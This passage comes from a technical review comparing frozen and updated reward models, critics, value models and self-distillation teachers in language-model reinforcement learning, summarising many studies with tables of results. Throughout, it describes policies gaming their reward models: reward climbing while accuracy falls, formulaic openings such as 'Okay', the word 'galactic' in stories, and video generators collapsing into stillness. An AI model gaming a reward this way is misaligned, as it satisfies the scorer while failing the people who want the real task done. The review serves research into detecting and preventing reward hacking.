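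Correcting for length did not solve this. Li and colleagues tried four strengths of correction without a pass mark and measured accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems. The starting policy scored 21.2%.

| Strength of length correction | Change in answer length | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
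| 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

With the strongest correction, the policy outperformed PPO with checked answers for a while, which peaked at 25.0%. The policy then began to repeat itself. The number of times the result appeared in an answer rose from about 2 to 68, and almost no answer finished within the length limit. Pooled AUC fell only from 0.968 to 0.932 in this run, even though the policy lost nearly half its best accuracy.

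A pass mark prevents much of this because a policy gains nothing by raising the score of an answer that already passes. It must be combined with the length correction. In a run with a pass mark of 0.6 and no correction, answers became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by about 4 points. With both, average length stayed within 13% of its starting value, but the peak score on AIME 2026 was lower as a result, averaging 25.7% across the three runs.

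The critic could also judge unfinished answers if they were long enough. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half the answers in each batch were incomplete. After Li and colleagues refitted the correction and pass mark for this limit, the policy averaged 47.6% on two tests during training, compared with 46.6% for PPO with checked answers and the same limit.

The method failed when answers were limited to 1,024 tokens. Fewer than 1% of answers finished, and only 21% of those above the pass mark were correct. A policy trained with this limit improved on its short training answers, but its accuracy with a normal limit fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. That run used the raw score as its reward, which had also failed with longer answers, so the short limit was not the only possible cause.

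Li and colleagues also tested the critic on long answers they had cut to 1,024 tokens. This test did not reveal the problem. Of the answers above the pass mark, 88% counted as correct, probably because each cut answer kept the result of its full version. The critic had learned to predict success for a policy that could keep writing, but the policy could not do so under the real limit. For most of these answers, the critic was therefore predicting an outdated target, even if it judged the visible reasoning well.

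### Why the two results differ

The two studies differ in so many ways that neither contradicts the other.

| | Image judge | Mathematics critic |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of its judgements | The starting model's general ability to interpret images | 563,200 checked answers |
| Relation to the starting policy | Same version | 100 training steps later |
| Reward | Continuous score | Pass or fail, corrected for length |
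| Length of training | 2,000 steps | 310 to 378 steps |
| Change in quality | 7.6 points lower on GenEval | 1.1 points higher across four tests |
| Accuracy measured against | Three outside models | A program that checks answers |

The critic's training gave it a large advantage over Chen and Pan's judge, which had no comparable training on checked examples. The critic had been trained on answers from a closely related policy to make the same distinction that the reward depended on. Its training also covered 100 steps of that policy's further improvement, so some of the answers it later judged were probably similar to ones it had trained on.

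Another result from the mathematics study suggests that good training can matter more than closeness to the policy. Li and colleagues had the critics from steps 200 and 800 score the same answers, which the policy generated between steps 100 and 200. The step-800 critic had an AUC of 0.94 and the step-200 critic 0.91, although the step-200 critic was much closer in time to the policy. This makes sense for finished answers, because their correctness does not depend on how a policy would continue. But the step-800 critic had also trained on answers from that early period, so the comparison does not test how well a critic scores answers from a policy it was not trained on.

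The mathematics policy also probably didn't drift far. It had already been through 700 steps of PPO, the further run was short, and even training on checked answers raised its average by only 1.8 points. Li and colleagues don't report its KL divergence from the starting policy, but the entropy of its choices fell by about a third, so it did change somewhat. The result supports freezing a well-trained critic for a short final stage of training, but it doesn't show that the critic would stay accurate through the drift of a full training run.

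The form of the reward probably also contributed. When Li and colleagues removed the pass mark but kept the same critic and starting policy, their policy also improved and then declined. Chen and Pan did not try a pass mark, so it is unclear how much one would have protected their judge. A longer mathematics run, with accuracy measured separately within each problem, would help separate the effects of drift from those of the reward's form.

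### Value models as critics and baselines

In Li and colleagues' method, the critic's errors affect the reward itself, whereas a stale baseline only adds noise. Other methods fall between these two cases. They keep a separate source of reward while training the value model, but then use the frozen value model to decide which tokens to reinforce.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present Decoupled Value Policy Optimization in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*. They trained a value model on scored answers from several language models, froze it, and used its Q-value for each token in place of PPO's advantage. They could then train the policy without a reward model or a trainable critic. They argue that this loses nothing, because a critic trained on a fixed reward model receives no new human judgements.

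That argument leaves out what a critic learns from new answers, which contain no new preferences but do show how the current policy tends to continue from a partial answer. The formal result assumes that the frozen model's values are close to the current policy's, which may stop being true as training goes on. In principle, the value model can take sample answers as input to indicate which policy it is evaluating. But the training examples in the experiments consist of a prompt, an answer and a score, and Huang and colleagues describe the resulting model as policy-agnostic.

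With Llama 3 8B, the frozen model chose the better answer in 68.1% of pairs from a preference dataset, compared with 60.6% for the critic from a finished PPO run. On a second dataset, the figures were 63.3% and 57.5%. Both tests used fixed answers, mostly unlike those the PPO critic had trained on. They show that the frozen model was better at judging preferences in general, but not whether its values for the current policy became less accurate during training.

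Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with the method scored 39.2 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, against 36.3 with PPO. In a setting with less prior training, the two methods were almost equal, at 11.8 and 11.7. With a 3-billion-parameter model, each step took 13 seconds, compared with 23 for PPO. These results are evidence that freezing can work well over one ordinary training run that includes a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues warn that fixed guidance may fail when conditions change a lot, and suggest occasionally refreshing it with new preference data.

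Another approach keeps the value model's parameters fixed but gives it current information about the policy. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) takes 256 prompts and a record of whether the policy solved each one, then predicts the policy's chance of solving a new prompt. If the policy improves, its recent record improves too, and the prediction can change without retraining. V0 makes predictions only at the start of an answer, so it can serve as a baseline or help decide how many attempts to give each problem, but it can't score individual steps.

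Zhang and colleagues tested it on about 247 checkpoints from each of three language models in training, and estimated the true success rates from ten attempts per prompt. One of their tests measures staleness directly, by checking whether the value model can predict which of two versions of the policy does better on the same prompt. If its predictions don't reflect the policy's progress, it will do no better than chance.

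| Value model | AUC for which prompts the policy solves | Accuracy in comparing two versions of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critic, updated at every checkpoint | 0.83–0.90 | 55–68% |
| Critic retrained from scratch at every checkpoint | 0.70–0.76 | 79–88% |
| V0 | 0.88–0.91 | 88–96% |

The ordinary critic identified hard prompts well but tracked the policy's progress poorly, even though it was updated throughout. Retraining it from scratch improved its tracking but made it worse at identifying hard prompts, probably because retraining discarded both old information about the policy and useful information about the prompts. An up-to-date value model can therefore still be inaccurate if it has too little data.

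V0 was not frozen in this comparison either. Zhang and colleagues trained it on examples from successive checkpoints, and the prompts could recur. On prompts that were not in its training data, its AUC fell to 0.69–0.71, while the ordinary critic's fell to 0.51–0.56. V0 still identified the better version of the policy 80 to 90% of the time. In a stricter test of freezing, they trained V0 only on early checkpoints, applied it to later ones, and report that its AUC remained high. The evidence that current examples can replace frequent retraining is promising, but the strongest figures come from a model trained on checkpoints from the policy's whole development.

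POISE (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026, *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*) uses a linear regression instead of a large value model to predict the policy's chance of success. The regression's inputs are the policy's internal activations and its uncertainty about each token. POISE takes the activations from the current policy and refits the regression at every step on a store of recent answers. This adds very little computation because the policy has already produced the inputs.

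POISE samples two answers to each prompt and uses the activations from one to set the baseline for the other. If the baseline came from an answer's own activations, a regression that could recognise every correct answer would predict 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Subtracting these predictions from the rewards would give zero for every answer, leaving the policy nothing to learn from.

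The regression predicted Qwen3-4B's success rates on held-out mathematics problems more accurately than a separately trained critic of the same size as the policy did. Choi and colleagues also report that its estimates remained stable during training. But the regression kept updating throughout, and they did not freeze it partway through to see how quickly its errors would grow.

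## Frozen and updated scorers compared in the same training run

Choi and colleagues' regression never stopped updating, so their results can't show how much harm freezing it would have done. A direct comparison trains the same policy twice, once with a frozen scorer and once with one that keeps learning. In the experiments that follow, updating helped more often than it hurt. But most of the updates also added information the frozen scorer never had, such as answers marked by a program or faults found by another model, and this information seems to matter more than the updating itself.

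### Correct answers from a checker

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models on 10,000 maths problems. The reward was a score from a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, which took the problem, the known answer and the policy's solution as input. They kept the reward model frozen in one run and updated it at every step on pairs of solutions in the other.

Each pair starts with one of the policy's solutions that a program, Math-Verify, has marked correct. A language model rewrites the solution so that it reaches a wrong answer. If the program still marks the rewritten version correct, the language model tries again. The update then raises the reward model's score for the original relative to the rewritten version.

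This design takes advantage of the fact that the program rejects correct solutions far more often than it accepts wrong ones. In a test on 1,098 solutions, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct (96%), so its acceptances make reliable positive examples. But it accepted only 63% of all the correct solutions, because it often couldn't read answers in unusual formats. Its rejections are less reliable, since 204 of the 738 solutions it rejected were correct, but this matters less for solutions that a model has deliberately spoiled.

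With the frozen reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the reward rose to nearly 1. With the updated one, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58%. The averages over five tests were:

| Reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Program only | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
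| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

Updating the scorer prevented a collapse, but it barely improved on two simpler options. Stopping the frozen run before it collapsed would have given about the same accuracy on MATH500. Using the checking program alone as the reward came within about half a point of the updated scorer on both models. The update depends on that program, so the method works only where a checker could have supplied the reward anyway.

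Hong and colleagues argue that the updates close loopholes before the policy can exploit them. But their pairs don't include any wrong solution that had fooled the reward model. The reward model may instead have changed too often for the policy to exploit any one version. A run that updated the reward model on pairs made from the starting model's solutions would help show whether the policy's current solutions mattered.

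The updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed test stayed near 89.7% throughout, so the updates did not damage it. The frozen model's accuracy on the same test could not change, even while the policy was exploiting that model, so developers can't use a fixed test to tell whether a scorer has gone stale.

### Step rewards from a ratio of two models

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, also used a program's marks, but to update a scorer that rewards every token. Their method, PRIME, builds the scorer from a language model that learns, πφ, and a reference model, πref. The score of a whole answer y is

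r(y) = β log(πφ(y)/πref(y)).

Since an answer's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, this score is a sum with one term per token:

r(y_t) = β log(πφ(y_t | y_<t)/πref(y_t | y_<t)),

where y_<t is the text before token t. With β = 0.05, the value in their experiments, a token with probability 0.6 under πφ and 0.3 under πref earns 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. Training needs only a mark for each finished answer. It moves σ(r(y)) towards 1 for correct answers and towards 0 for wrong ones. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) showed that a scorer of this form learns step rewards at no extra cost, and that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it.

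The running total of these rewards has an exact meaning. Take a partial answer and average πφ(y)/πref(y) over the ways πref might finish it. The probabilities that πφ gives to all the endings sum to one, so this average equals the ratio for the partial answer alone. The total after t tokens is therefore

v_t = β ln E_πref[exp(r(y)/β) | first t tokens].

This is the formula for V* from Brantley and colleagues' method, applied to a partial answer. It gives the value under the best policy for reward r with a KL penalty of strength β, rather than the average under πref. A weak reference model therefore doesn't make v_t an outdated target in the way it does for completion labels. Individual token rewards can still be wrong, because training fits only their sum. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) criticises the method for this mismatch between training on whole answers and scoring partial ones.

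Without discounting, the rewards from token t onwards add up to r(y) minus a baseline, v_{t−1}, which drops out of the average update. That leaves r(y), the scorer's judgement of the finished answer, which PRIME adds to the program's mark. The shaping theorem gives no protection here, because the final potential is r(y) itself. A scorer that misjudges finished answers can therefore mislead the policy. (PRIME's standard version also subtracts a group average at every token, which makes the total depend on the answer's length.)

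A comparison by Cui and colleagues supports this reading. Training worked much better when they used the token rewards as rewards than when they used the running total only as a baseline. The two versions differ by exactly r(y).

To test freezing, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math policy with three versions of the scorer. Two were first trained on 500,000 additional examples from Llama and Qwen models. One of these then stayed frozen, while the other kept learning from the program's marks on the policy's latest answers. The third learned only during the run. It began as a copy of the starting policy, so at first it gave every token a reward of zero.

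Cui and colleagues tracked how well each scorer separated the policy's correct answers from its wrong ones. The frozen scorer started out accurate but gradually became less so, while the updated scorers became more accurate. When the frozen and updated scorers had the same advance training, the policy did better with the updated one. It did best with the updated scorer that had no advance training, perhaps because that scorer had learned only from the policy's own answers.

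This is better evidence for fresh labels than the Cooper experiment. The new labels included the program's marks on the policy's wrong answers, so the scorer could learn from any that had fooled it. After 240 steps, PRIME with the updated scorer averaged 41.0% on seven tests of mathematics and programming, compared with 36.9% for training on the program's marks alone. Each PRIME step took 680 seconds instead of 531, but PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps, and so in about half the time.

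### Dividing by the starting model or a recent one

By default, PRIME uses the starting model π0 as πref. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the same kind of ratio to agents, but divides by the latest snapshot of the policy, π_old. The two rewards are related by

β log(πφ/π_old) = β log(πφ/π0) − β log(π_old/π0).

For the same πφ, dividing by the snapshot therefore has the same effect as subtracting a KL penalty towards the starting model. The policy receives less reward for text it has already learned to favour, unless πφ favours that text too. Further training of πφ can partly offset this reduction.

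Using a recent snapshot as the reference model also lowers the maximum score for correct answers as the policy improves, whereas keeping the starting model leaves that maximum fixed. The average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers is always 1, so if every correct answer gets the same score r and the reference model succeeds with probability p, r can't exceed β ln(1/p). At β = 0.05, this limit is 0.080 for a reference model that succeeds 20% of the time and 0.011 for one that succeeds 80% of the time. The scores of wrong answers can still fall without limit.

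### Internal states instead of new labels

A scorer can also update without outside labels. Chen and Pan's self-refreshed image judge recovered only briefly, but Huang, Xia and colleagues (*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, 2026) had more success by giving the scorer a new input. Besides the text of an answer, their reward model receives the policy's internal states, the numbers the policy's last layer computes for each token. A small added layer selects from these states and mixes the result into the reward model's own summary of the answer. The states get more weight as training goes on.

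After each policy update, the method pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and labels them preferred and rejected, so the labels come from the scorer's own scores. It trains the added layer and the scoring head on these pairs, with a second loss term that spreads the scores apart, and leaves the rest of the reward model frozen.

The table gives win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarises Reddit posts. The chatbot's win rates are adjusted for answer length. All the trained policies used the same algorithm.

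| Scorer | Chatbot | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Frozen after extra training on preference data | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Scoring head updated on its own labels | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Internal states added, no updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| Internal states added, with updates | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Updating the scoring head on its own labels raised the chatbot's score slightly but lowered the summariser's by more than eight points. Adding the internal states produced gains on both tasks, so the scorer did get useful information from them. When random noise replaced the states, the chatbot scored only 25.4%. With Llama 3, the full method also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out chatbot preferences from 72.3% to 78.6%.

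It is less clear that the policy's internal states have to be current. They come from a second language model, so they may contain information about an answer that the reward model misses, and a saved copy of the policy might supply much the same information. Huang and colleagues did not include internal states from a saved copy among their controls. Their result shows that a scorer can improve without outside labels, but not that it improved by following the policy's drift.

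### A video scorer that follows the generator

A video generator starts from noise in a compressed representation and gradually removes the noise. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a scorer that reads the unfinished representation, which avoids decoding every video. When the scorer was frozen, the average score it gave rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 training steps, while a measure of motion in the videos fell from 68 to 28.

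The updated version refits the scorer's final layers several times for every step of the generator. Each example contains a preferred real video, a less preferred real video and the generator's current attempt at the same prompt. The scorer learns to rank the preferred video above the other two. The method assumes that the generator's attempt is worse than the preferred video, without anyone judging it. This is reasonable for a weak generator, but the labels would become wrong if the generator's videos became better than the real ones.

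Su and colleagues first combined this updating with a fixed high target for the generator's score. Their final method, CORE, updates the scorer in the same way but changes the generator's objective. CORE stops raising a generated video's score once it matches the score of the real video for that prompt, and it keeps the generated video's features close to the real video's.

| Training | Step | Motion | Image quality | Average of six measures |
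|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Frozen scorer | 500 | 67.1 | 60.0 | 80.6 |
| Updated scorer, fixed target | 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 | 83.6 |
| Updated scorer, fixed target | 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 | 73.4 |
| CORE | 600 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 84.1 |

With a fixed target, updating the scorer improved the videos briefly, but then they collapsed into near stillness. Some of the six measures rose during the collapse because still videos score well on frame-to-frame consistency. A second run with a higher learning rate collapsed sooner. Updating the scorer therefore didn't prevent exploitation until the generator's objective was also changed.

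The size of CORE's improvement is uncertain. The paper's detailed results list two CORE runs at step 600 that average 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the starting model. But on the full VBench test, which covers more measures, CORE scored 84.9 and the starting model 84.0. The final comparison ran for only 100 generator steps after a shared warm-up, so it doesn't show how long CORE would stay stable.

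### Retraining on known exploits

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) found that training the reward model to give lower scores to answers that had exploited it did not prevent exploitation for long. The paper's own method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model frozen and adds penalties that change during training.

Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers together with their reward scores. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and describes at most one new habit as a penalty. A smaller model then checks every answer for all the active penalties. The reward is

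r_RM − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply),

where r_RM is the frozen reward model's score. Dynalize drops a penalty when none of the sampled answers trigger it any longer.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising, but scores on outside benchmarks rose and then fell. About 60% of the counsellor's replies came to start with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

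| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, late average | Stories, best | Stories, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The penalties raised both the best score and the late score, so stopping the ordinary run early would not have matched their results. The language model GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and scored the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize. But Dynalize's lead was almost identical with Kimi-K3 as the judge, with a late average of 4.05 against 3.59.

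For the retraining test, Baldo and colleagues made about 15,000 new pairs from counselling replies produced in earlier training. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and scored highly with the original reward model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so examples, retrained the reward model, froze it and trained a new policy. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Most of the exploits in the new run differed from the earlier ones.

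The new reward model thus had outside evidence about the old policy's faults, but none about faults that no policy had yet shown. Its accuracy on a fixed preference test was 78.6%, against 78.5% for the original, so that test gave no warning. The experiment retrained the reward model once and then froze it again. A reward model that kept learning from new exploits might have done better, as reward models did in the repeated labelling rounds with gold models, but it would also have required more resources than adding penalties. Dynalize needs a judge model to read every answer, and it can penalise a habit only after the policy has started to show it.

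### Labels that had hardly changed

Refreshing can also waste time. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained language models to predict their own behaviour. In one task, the model estimates how likely a particular edit to a prompt is to change its answer. The label comes from running the model several times on both versions of the prompt, so it can become outdated as training changes how the model answers.

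In most of their experiments, Zeng and colleagues computed the labels once, from the starting model. To test refreshing the labels, they interrupted the training of Llama 3.1 8B every 30, 62 or 125 steps, ran the current model on 100 or 1,000 examples, and replaced the old ones. They first did this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written answers. With the best answer format, the model reached an AUC of 0.731 without refreshing and 0.718 to 0.725 with it. Refreshing added 25 to 60% to the training time.

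Their explanation is that the model's answers had drifted too little after about 250 steps for new labels to differ much from old ones. They trained only a small set of added parameters, which probably limited the drift. Noise in the labels would also hide a small change. If a label averages five runs and the true rate is near one half, its variance is about 0.05. A drift of five percentage points in the true rate adds only 0.0025 to the squared error of an old label, which is a twentieth of the error that noise causes in any label, old or new.

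Small drift doesn't explain Zeng and colleagues' reinforcement learning results, because replacing labels with nearly identical ones should do no harm. The AUC peaked at 0.700 without refreshing, but refreshing lowered the peak to between 0.665 and 0.506, which is about the level of guessing, and replacing more labels made it worse. The test examples came from the same collection as the training examples, so if their labels still described the starting model, the test favoured training on old labels. On a broader set of nine tasks, a refreshed run scored 0.039, one without refreshing scored 0.037, and a longer one without refreshing scored 0.070. These results are a good reason not to refresh labels in short runs of this kind, but they provide little evidence about runs in which the policy's behaviour changes a lot.

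### When updating pays

Updating a scorer can help only if the policy has moved far enough to make the old scores misleading. Even then, stopping early is an easy alternative, and it would have worked about as well in the Cooper experiment. Updating helps more when the policy can still learn after the frozen scorer starts to fail, as it could in both of Baldo and colleagues' tasks.

Updating the scorer also requires evidence that the policy does not control. Wrong answers marked by a program qualify, as do faults found by a separate model, as long as the policy has not learned to fool that model too. A scorer's own labels do not qualify, and training on them made Huang and colleagues' summaries worse until they added the internal states. Their full method is the main exception, since it improved without outside judgement.

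Before committing to regular updates, developers can test the frozen scorer against outside labels on a few hundred of the policy's current answers. If the labels are based on the chance of success, they can run new completions from the current policy and see how far the success rates have moved. If little has changed, an update would mostly add work. If the scorer has become less accurate, they can use the new labels to start retraining it.

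## The starting model as a fixed teacher

In self-distillation, the policy, called the student, answers a problem, and a copy of the same model, called the teacher, scores every token of the answer. The teacher's prompt also includes a correct solution or written feedback. The method is on-policy because the current student writes the text being scored. Developers need neither a larger model nor a trained scorer, but they have to decide which version of the student to copy, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the frozen starting model is the best choice.

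### The reward for one token

Let x be the problem, c the teacher's extra context and y_<t the text before token t. If π is the student and π_T the teacher, the token's reward is

r_t = log [π_T(y_t | x, c, y_<t) / π(y_t | x, y_<t)].

Suppose the student has just found that the longer side of the rectangle is 17. The teacher has the solution in its prompt, so it gives a high probability to concluding and a low one to checking. With invented probabilities for two possible next words, the rewards are:

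| Next word | Student | Teacher | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Therefore" | 0.20 | 0.60 | ln 3 = +1.10 |
| "Wait" | 0.30 | 0.06 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 |

Training makes "Therefore" more likely and "Wait" less likely until the student's probabilities match the teacher's, at which point every reward is zero.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used expert demonstrations as the extra context. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems by itself and 100% with a demonstration in its prompt. The model with the demonstration, which serves as the teacher, was only 0.68 nats from the starting model, while a model trained to imitate the demonstrations was 1.26 nats away. A student can therefore learn a lot from this teacher without drifting far from the starting model.

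With a frozen teacher, the method has a built-in KL penalty. For a whole answer y, let r_c(y) = log [π0(y | x, c)/π0(y | x)], which measures how much more likely the context makes that answer under the starting model. Then

KL(π ‖ teacher) = KL(π ‖ π0) − E_π[r_c(y)].

Matching the teacher is the same as maximising a fixed reward, r_c, with a KL penalty of strength 1 towards the starting model, so training has a fixed end point.

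A teacher that copies the student has no such end point. In the example, the solution multiplies the odds of "Therefore" by six, from 0.25 to 1.5. If it always does so, a teacher copied from a student that has reached a probability of 0.60 gives the word 0.90, and once the student matches that, the next copy gives it 0.98. After n copies, the target is proportional to π0(y) × exp(n × r_c(y)), which is the optimum for a KL penalty n times weaker. This helps if the solution moves the model towards better reasoning, but it also amplifies any bad habit that comes with having the solution. In practice, the context may have less effect as the student learns.

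### Which copy to use

Instead of the frozen starting model, developers can use the current student as the teacher, or an exponential moving average (EMA) copy, whose parameters move a fraction α of the way towards the student's after each update. They can also restart the teacher by replacing it with the current student every few updates and keeping it fixed in between.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared the first three teachers. The frozen teacher gave stable training but consistently weaker results, using the current student as the teacher made training diverge, and the EMA copy worked best. They explain that a frozen teacher does not reflect what the student has learned, while a current one amplifies small random changes. They did not test either explanation separately.

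Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found the opposite on mathematics. They used self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long reasoning before it answers. The teacher's context was a correct solution from the student's earlier attempts. An EMA teacher with α = 5% shortened answers and lowered accuracy more than the frozen starting model did.

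*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also used SDPO on mathematics, with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and included restarts every ten updates. *Train Ahead, Distill Back* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B in its non-reasoning mode on mathematics. In *Fewer Tokens, More Self-Teaching* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the extra information was visual. The teacher received all the tokens that represent an image, while the student received 5% of them.

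| Study | Before training | Frozen teacher | Current student | EMA teacher | Restarted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, demonstrations | – | Stable but weaker | Diverged | Best | – |
| Kim and colleagues, mathematics | – | Better | – | Worse | – |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 67.4% | 71.9% | – | 65.3% | 72.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, mathematics | 16.7% | 27.5% | 25.1% | 25.8% | – |
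| Li and colleagues, images | 68.6% | 82.3% | – | 81.3% | – |

The percentages are averages over different tests, so they can be compared only within a row. For images, they are shares of the model's performance with the full image. The frozen teacher beat the EMA copy in four of the five studies, but two of those leads were under two points.

The restarted teacher's lead of 1.1 points over the frozen one is also small, although it was ahead on all five of the tests averaged. Wang and colleagues' results from training on tool use suggest how much chance could matter. The average over six tests was 68.2% with a frozen teacher, 65.5% with α = 0.5%, 64.8% with 1%, 66.1% with 2% and 67.2% with 5%. It is hard to see why a slow-moving teacher would do worse than both a fixed one and a faster one, so some of these differences are probably noise.

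The rate α and the length of training determine how far an EMA teacher moves. After 50 updates, the length of most of Wang and colleagues' runs, the starting model still has 61% of the weight in a teacher with α = 1% and 8% in one with α = 5%. Slow EMA teachers are therefore close to frozen ones in a short run. This fits the mathematics results, where the average stayed between 68.4% and 69.1% for every rate up to 2% and fell to 63.7% at 5%.

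### Freshness or constant movement

Wang and colleagues tested whether the fast EMA teacher failed because it was too close to the student or because it kept moving. For comparison, they built a teacher that moved 40% of the way toward the student every ten updates and stayed fixed in between. They chose 40% because an EMA teacher with α = 5% moves that far toward a fixed student in ten updates (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). In a long run, both teachers would lag about 19 updates behind the student on average.

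The teacher that moved in jumps did better, averaging 71.8% compared with 65.3%, and scoring 55.0% compared with 34.4% on the AIME competition problems. The fully restarted teacher was much fresher than either, lagging by about five updates, and did better still. These results are good evidence that constant movement caused the damage in these runs, and that a fresh teacher is safe if it stays fixed for a while.

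With the starting model as a frozen teacher, the divergence between teacher and student gradually declined. The paper takes this as a sign that the teacher was becoming outdated, but it is a less convincing reason for restarting the teacher, because the divergence would also decline if the student were simply learning what the teacher had to offer. The score was only slightly higher after restarts, but that is more direct evidence.

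### Confidence that feeds on itself

Kim and colleagues attribute the EMA teacher's poor result to a feedback loop. A teacher with the solution in its prompt expresses little doubt, so the student learns to express less too. The student's weights are then averaged into the teacher, which becomes even more confident.

They tested parts of this explanation. On 100 problems, the model used words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe" about 183 times per answer when it wasn't given a solution and 9 times when it was. Giving it the solution also shortened its answers from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900. During self-distillation, the teacher's predictions differed from the student's much more than average on these words. For "Hmm" at the start of a sentence, the KL divergence was 6.8 times the average.

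The missing words seem to matter for accuracy. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written with the solution in the prompt, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. With 800 correct answers written without the solution, accuracy was 51.0%. They also trained with GRPO on rewards from an answer-checker, with a penalty for using ten words that express uncertainty. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation.

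These experiments show that a teacher with the solution discourages doubt and that discouraging doubt can harm reasoning. They do not test the last step in the loop, in which an updated teacher becomes more confident and passes that confidence to the student. The sharper shortening under the EMA teacher is consistent with this step. But if growing confidence were enough to cause the harm, Wang and colleagues' full restarts, which copy the student's habits into the teacher more completely, should have caused it too.

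One difference between the experiments may explain this. Kim and colleagues' teacher scores every token, including the reasoning. Wang and colleagues' standard version leaves the reasoning out, so the teacher has no direct influence on how often the student stops to check. They also ran a version that includes it, and it was much worse for mathematics:

| Training task and test | Tokens the teacher scores | Frozen | α = 1% | α = 5% |
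|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, tested on AIME | Answer only | 56.4% | 56.0% | 34.4% |
| Mathematics, tested on AIME | Reasoning too | 38.1% | 37.7% | 8.1% |
| Tool use, tested on new tools | Answer only | 76.0% | 76.0% | 77.7% |
| Tool use, tested on new tools | Reasoning too | 80.6% | 80.4% | 77.1% |

The starting model scored 32.7% on AIME and 76.3% on the tool test. In tool use, where the reasoning is short and follows a fixed format, scoring the reasoning helped with a frozen teacher, and a fast EMA teacher did little harm. In mathematics, scoring the reasoning removed most of the gain even with a frozen teacher, and combining it with the fast EMA teacher did severe harm. The choice of teacher therefore matters more for some tasks than for others, which may partly explain why Shenfeld and colleagues succeeded with an EMA teacher. They trained on science questions, tool use, medicine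 and new facts, but not on mathematics or programming.

Self-distillation can lower accuracy even when the teacher is frozen. In Kim and colleagues' setting, with full solutions in the prompt, it reduced accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40% of its starting value, while GRPO raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%. A frozen teacher's scores can also change during training, even though its parameters don't, because the solutions in its prompt come from the student. Qwen3-8B's answers shortened by about 900 tokens and later grew slightly longer. Kim and colleagues conjecture that the shorter solutions gave the teacher less information.

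Kim and colleagues also varied the number of training problems, and used the results to explain why self-distillation does well on narrower subjects. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO on the training problems. The chemistry data on which SDPO had previously beaten GRPO contain only six main types of problem. So doubt seems to matter less when the same kinds of problem recur. They did not vary the teacher in this experiment, so it remains a guess that narrow tasks also make moving teachers safer.

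### Several tasks in a row

The risk of updating the teacher during training is clearer in longer runs where the tasks change. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn, and measured its average score on ten tests after each stage.

| Training | Before | Mathematics | Science | Tool use | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.6% | 64.5% | 66.9% | 69.1% | 69.9% |
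| SDPO, frozen teacher | 61.6% | 64.3% | 67.0% | 59.0% | 52.6% |
| SDPO, EMA teacher (α = 5%) | 61.6% | 60.6% | 55.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |

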